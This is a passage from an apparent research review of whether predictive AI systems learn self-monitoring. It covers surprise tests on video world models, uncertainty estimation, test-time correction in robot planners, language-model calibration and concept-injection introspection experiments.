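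| Predicting its own actions gives a system a useful self-model | Two similar networks learn from the same recordings, and the one that predicts the actions is better at foreseeing its own mistakes | Both are equally good or equally bad at it |
| Predicting people leads to self-monitoring | A network that learns only to predict people who react to it also learns to detect its own errors | It learns how people see it, but detects its errors only after post-training |
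| Estimating precision leads to self-monitoring | A network learns which of its own judgements are unreliable without a special level for this | This happens only when designers add such a level |
| Monitoring has to be built in | Removing System M leaves the predictions intact, but the system stops asking for help when it needs it | A similar system without System M asks for help at the right times |

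A fair test would have to give every system a way to ask for help. A model that only predicts has no such action, so we couldn't infer from its failure to ask whether it had detected a problem. But if an engineer also adds the rule for when to ask, only the confidence estimate that the rule uses could have come from learning to predict.

Both sides could therefore be partly right. System M needs error and confidence signals, and learning to predict might produce them even if it doesn't produce the rules for using them. If an outer search found good rules using a fitness function with no explicit term for self-monitoring, engineers wouldn't have to write those rules by hand. But this would be evidence that selection by a reward can produce self-monitoring, not that prediction alone can.

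## What have experiments found about self-monitoring in predictive systems?

Learning to predict gives a world model an error signal, but engineers have had to build the parts that turn this signal into confidence or action. Language models seem to learn well-calibrated probabilities from prediction alone. So far, they have reported their internal states accurately only after further training, and researchers disagree about what those reports measure.

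### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, and timing how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model received the first frames of a video and predicted the latent states of the frames that followed, and the researchers measured its prediction error. The videos came in pairs that differed in one event, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out or vanished. The model passed if its error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

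V-JEPA scored 98% on a set of video pairs called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video also beat chance on IntPhys. The training included no labels for possible and impossible events, so this is good evidence that a model can learn from prediction alone that objects keep existing when they are out of sight. The evidence is weaker for other rules, such as solidity and collisions, where V-JEPA did not clearly beat untrained networks.

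The high score on IntPhys did not carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used detailed environments, moving cameras and objects that stayed hidden for longer. V-JEPA scored 54% and V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%.

LeWorldModel passed a simpler test. Maes and colleagues altered recordings from Two-Room, Push-T and the cube task so that an object either jumped to a random place or suddenly changed colour. The jump raised the model's prediction error significantly in all three environments. The colour change raised it less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

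### Large errors for possible events

A robot sees only one version of each event, so it can't compare a possible video with an impossible one. It needs a fixed limit above which it treats an error as a sign of trouble. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, tested whether such a limit would work for V-JEPA 2. They simulated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening, and had it either stop at that height or keep falling:

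| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The error was therefore larger for the impossible event above the opening, but larger for the possible event above the platform. An error threshold set using separate scenes classified 53.9% of the clips correctly, with possible and impossible events weighted equally. It wrongly labeled about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the ball landed on the platform.

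A simple classifier that Hristov and colleagues trained on V-JEPA 2's latent states told possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 58% accuracy. So a model can contain relevant information that its prediction error doesn't reflect.

Their results also complicate the finding about colour, because in some comparisons changing an object's colour raised LeWorldModel's error more than giving the model the wrong action did. Maes and colleagues had compared colour changes with jumps to random places, which are much more drastic than a wrong action. The experiment with the ball used only one family of simulated scenes, but one clear failure is enough to show that a large error doesn't always mean something impossible has happened.

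Averaging a model's error over a whole video can also hide where the error occurs. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) separately measured the error in the parts of each video where the impossible event was visible, using a small V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by infants and young children. The model's average error gave the correct answer for 66 of 150 pairs, but in 19 of those 66, the error was not larger where the impossible event happened. In another 24 pairs, the local error was right and the average was wrong.

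That model was early in training. By the end, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, though they can agree when both are wrong. Prediction error can therefore indicate surprise, but an engineer who wants a robot to stop when something goes wrong would have to check what the error responds to in that robot's surroundings.

### World models that estimate their uncertainty

A planner needs to know which predictions to distrust before it acts, but surprise can only be measured afterwards. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes C³, a method that trains a video generator to estimate its confidence in each small part of every frame it predicts. The estimate might be high for a table and low for the gripper above it. In tests on DROID and another large collection of robot videos, the estimates were well calibrated on familiar kinds of scene and helped to identify unfamiliar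 ones.

C³ shows that a world model can estimate uncertainty before an event. This ability came from training an added confidence estimate to be accurate, not from predicting frames alone.

Other researchers leave the world model unchanged and add a separate detector. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds one to DINO-WM. The detector is a network that compresses each predicted state and tries to reconstruct it. It trains on the same data as the world model, so it reconstructs familiar states better than unfamiliar ones. The planner avoids plans that lead to badly reconstructed states, which significantly improved DINO-WM's performance. The combined system has both monitoring and control, but the world model learned neither.

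A failure can also leave a scene that is familiar to the model. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a world model's uncertainty as a warning that a two-armed robot has failed. In one example, the robot dropped a cable. Once the cable was out of view, the uncertainty returned to normal because the scene again looked like an ordinary one in which the robot holds nothing. A system that checked the uncertainty only then would miss the failure.

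The slippery floor that misled an ensemble of DINO-WM predictors would also be a problem for novelty detectors. Khan and Šiljak point out that novelty detection relies on the assumption that anything new in the world will look new to the model. A slippery floor can look exactly like a normal one, so the detector can't detect the difference until the block slides too far.

### Correcting the model while it plans

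A robot can detect that a floor is slippery by pushing a block and comparing the result with its prediction. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to correct a world model during planning. The method starts with an ordinary reward-free JEPA that plans towards a goal image and replans after every few actions. Before each replanning, it makes one small adjustment to the last layers of the encoder and predictor to reduce the prediction error on the five most recent transitions.

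The correction uses the same kind of loss as the original training, so it needs no reward or human label. It adds at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. At the end of the task, the program restores the original model.

The method nearly doubled success at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes. It also made up for a lack of training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded in 28.1% of trials without correction and 60.8% with it. An uncorrected model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded in only 43.5%. The gains were modest when the researchers changed a grey block to red, probably because the model used colour to tell the block from a fixed marker.

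Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, investigated why this works. They repeatedly reset a simulator to the same state, tried nine different actions, and split the model's errors into an offset that was the same for every action and a part that depended on the action.

An offset changes which plan seems to reach the goal, even though it doesn't change the predicted differences between plans. Suppose the goal is at (4, 0) and the first number in every prediction is 1 too high. The planner picks a plan predicted to end at (4, 0), but the robot ends up at (3, 0). Subtracting 1 from the first number in every prediction fixes the problem.

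AdaJEPA cut the strength of the offset by about half and the error that depended on the action by only 7%, on an unfamiliar block shape. The researchers then took the average shift that a version of AdaJEPA had learned and simply added it to the original model's predictions. These are the success rates for a familiar shape and an unfamiliar one:

| Model | Familiar shape | Unfamiliar shape |
|---|---|---|
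| Original model | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| AdaJEPA | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Original model plus AdaJEPA's shift | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Original model plus a shift from the previous attempt | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Fast and slow corrections together | 86.7% | 77.3% |

The shift alone provided 91% of the improvement. But part of the offset is specific to the situation in which it arose, so reusing the shift from the previous attempt made planning worse than no correction. Niu and colleagues therefore combine a fast correction, which the program discards after each attempt, with a slow one, which it keeps and which learns from many attempts. The slow correction also reduces errors that depend on the action.

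AdaJEPA registers its errors and uses them to change what the robot does next, so the whole system meets Nelson and Narens's description of monitoring and control. But engineers wrote the rule for using the errors, and the program applies it after every few actions, even if the last prediction was nearly perfect. The model also doesn't estimate whether its next plan will work. After the update, it predicts better, but it doesn't represent that it was wrong or which situations it handles badly, so it couldn't use this information to ask for help.

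### Calibration in base language models

Researchers can study what prediction alone produces more directly in language models, because they can test the same model before and after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models also wrote answers and then estimated the probability that each was true. These estimates were informative and improved with model size.

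Estimating whether a particular answer is true is closer to self-monitoring than calibration is, because the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones. But it might judge its own answers the same way it would judge someone else's, without any special access to how it produced them, just as a student can mark her own essay by checking the facts.

In the best-known comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. The model may not have lost the information, since Kadavath and colleagues had found that a single adjustment, making all the probabilities less extreme, largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human preferences.

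*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. Overconfidence raises the prediction loss, as in the example of the ball that rolls left 70% of the time. If a model is overconfident about a whole group of answers, lowering their probabilities is such a simple correction that training should already have made it.

This argument applies most directly to the probabilities of words, but people care about the meaning of the whole answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 70 of 100 answers meant "Paris", they counted the model's confidence in Paris as 70%. Base models were also well calibrated by this measure.

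Their explanation is that a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it would give each possible answer. This limited knowledge of its own behaviour would develop because it lowers the prediction loss. The theory implies that calibration should fail when the model has to reason at length before it can tell what its answer will be, and the experiments confirmed this. Post-training with reinforcement learning also made calibration worse.

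This is the best evidence that learning to predict can produce part of what self-monitoring requires. But to measure the model's confidence, someone has to collect 100 answers and count how often each one appears. A model that would say "Paris" 70 times in 100 may still give a single answer without any sign of doubt.

### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem after post-training to the way people score language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher, on average, than "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right has an expected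 score of zero, the same as "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models from 2025 had almost the same accuracy on a test of short factual questions and differed mainly in how often they guessed instead of declining to answer. o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini to 33%.

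Both models had gone through post-training, so post-training doesn't always make a model guess. To know when to abstain, a model still needs a useful confidence signal, and that signal sometimes fails. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Simhi and colleagues in which different models gave false answers with high certainty on a range of tasks. Having a model decline questions when it is uncertain would not prevent these mistakes.

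### What happens when researchers inject a thought?

Calibration tests evaluate a model's answers about the world. To test whether a model can report a change inside itself, researchers use concept injection, in which they add the activation pattern for a concept to the model's activations.

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and named a concept he had injected in about 20% of trials when he used the right strength and injected it about two-thirds of the way through the network. In a less direct test, he put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

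*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares models at different stages of training. The base version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that did not, so its reports did not indicate whether one had occurred. The post-trained version detected 10.8% of injections at a fairly low strength and gave no false alarms.

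The developers of OLMo, another open model, released versions from each stage of its training, which makes it possible to see where the ability appears. The base model raised many false alarms, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the words of good example answers, did not help. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and minimises

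L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

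The researchers then trained OLMo in several ways and subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of detections. A score of zero means that the reports are useless:

| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −11.5 |
| More fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
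| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 |

Models learned to report injections from the contrast between good and bad answers, not from supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as a base model's training, so these results are evidence that more prediction, at least of this kind, doesn't teach a model to report injections.

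This doesn't show that reward is necessary. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of pairs, without generating and scoring new answers. But it is derived from the problem of maximising a learned reward while staying close to the original model, so it isn't a pure prediction method either. The ability appeared before OLMo's reinforcement learning stage, so that stage was not needed to produce it.

### Does a base model know more than it reports?

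A base model continues text, and a conversation about injected thoughts could plausibly continue with either "yes" or "no". Its reports could therefore be useless either because it has no information about the injection or because nothing in its training connected that information to its answers. DPO's success on the base model fits the second explanation, because a short period of training is more likely to reveal an ability than to create one. But the same researchers traced detection in the post-trained Gemma to a particular circuit and found no such circuit in the base model.

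Written answers can understate what a network represents. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked for signs of injection in the probabilities that open models give to possible answers, and found stronger signals in the middle layers than in the last one. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

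Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify what. Even the best DPO version of OLMo detected the injection and correctly named the concept in only 7.0% of trials.

The test is also artificial. Nobody injects concepts into a model while it learns to predict text, so detecting them would not have lowered its loss. A model could fail this test and still be good at recognising its own wrong answers, a skill more useful for predicting its training data.

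### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

People can often tell when they are guessing, even if an observer can't. Researchers call this privileged access. A model has it if it can detect something about itself that another system couldn't infer from the same text.

Singh and colleagues tested the evidence that models can access their own internal states and found it weak. Models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from an unusual input, so their success in concept-injection tests may come from a general ability to detect anomalies. In another kind of test, a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its internal states. Singh and colleagues found that a separate classifier could predict these labels equally well from the input text alone, so success on this test does not show that the model used its internal states.

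Some evidence also supports privileged access. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour without reasoning step by step. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word, such as the fifth, of an answer it had not yet written. In another, it had to predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

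This advantage can have a fairly simple cause. Naphade and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards, it was better at saying what its first word would be, although they had never trained it on that kind of question. The training used ordinary word prediction, so predicting text can give a model some knowledge of its behaviour. But the model may only have learned to associate each question with a word, which it repeated when asked about its answer. This would not require it to examine its internal states, and would not tell it whether the answer was right.

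### Agents that never learned a human language

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people noticing their own mistakes, so they may imitate self-monitoring without doing it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) avoids this problem by using agents that start with no language. Two agents have to coordinate, but each observes only its own state. They can send each other one of seven symbols at a time and must learn what the symbols mean.

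The environment also echoes an agent's messages back to it, sometimes wrongly. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the message they had meant to send, and to respond to the mismatch, without a built-in module for comparing the two. A control tested whether an agent was comparing the echo with its own message by using echoes from a different round. The symbols were just as common in these echoes but had no connection to what the agent had just sent.

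This behaviour involves both monitoring and control, and it can't come from human text. But it depends on the echo, which the researchers supplied. The agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward for succeeding at the joint task and no separate objective for predicting their own states. So a reward can produce a simple form of self-monitoring when noticing one's own errors helps with the task. Training the same agents with a prediction loss instead would show whether prediction can also produce it.
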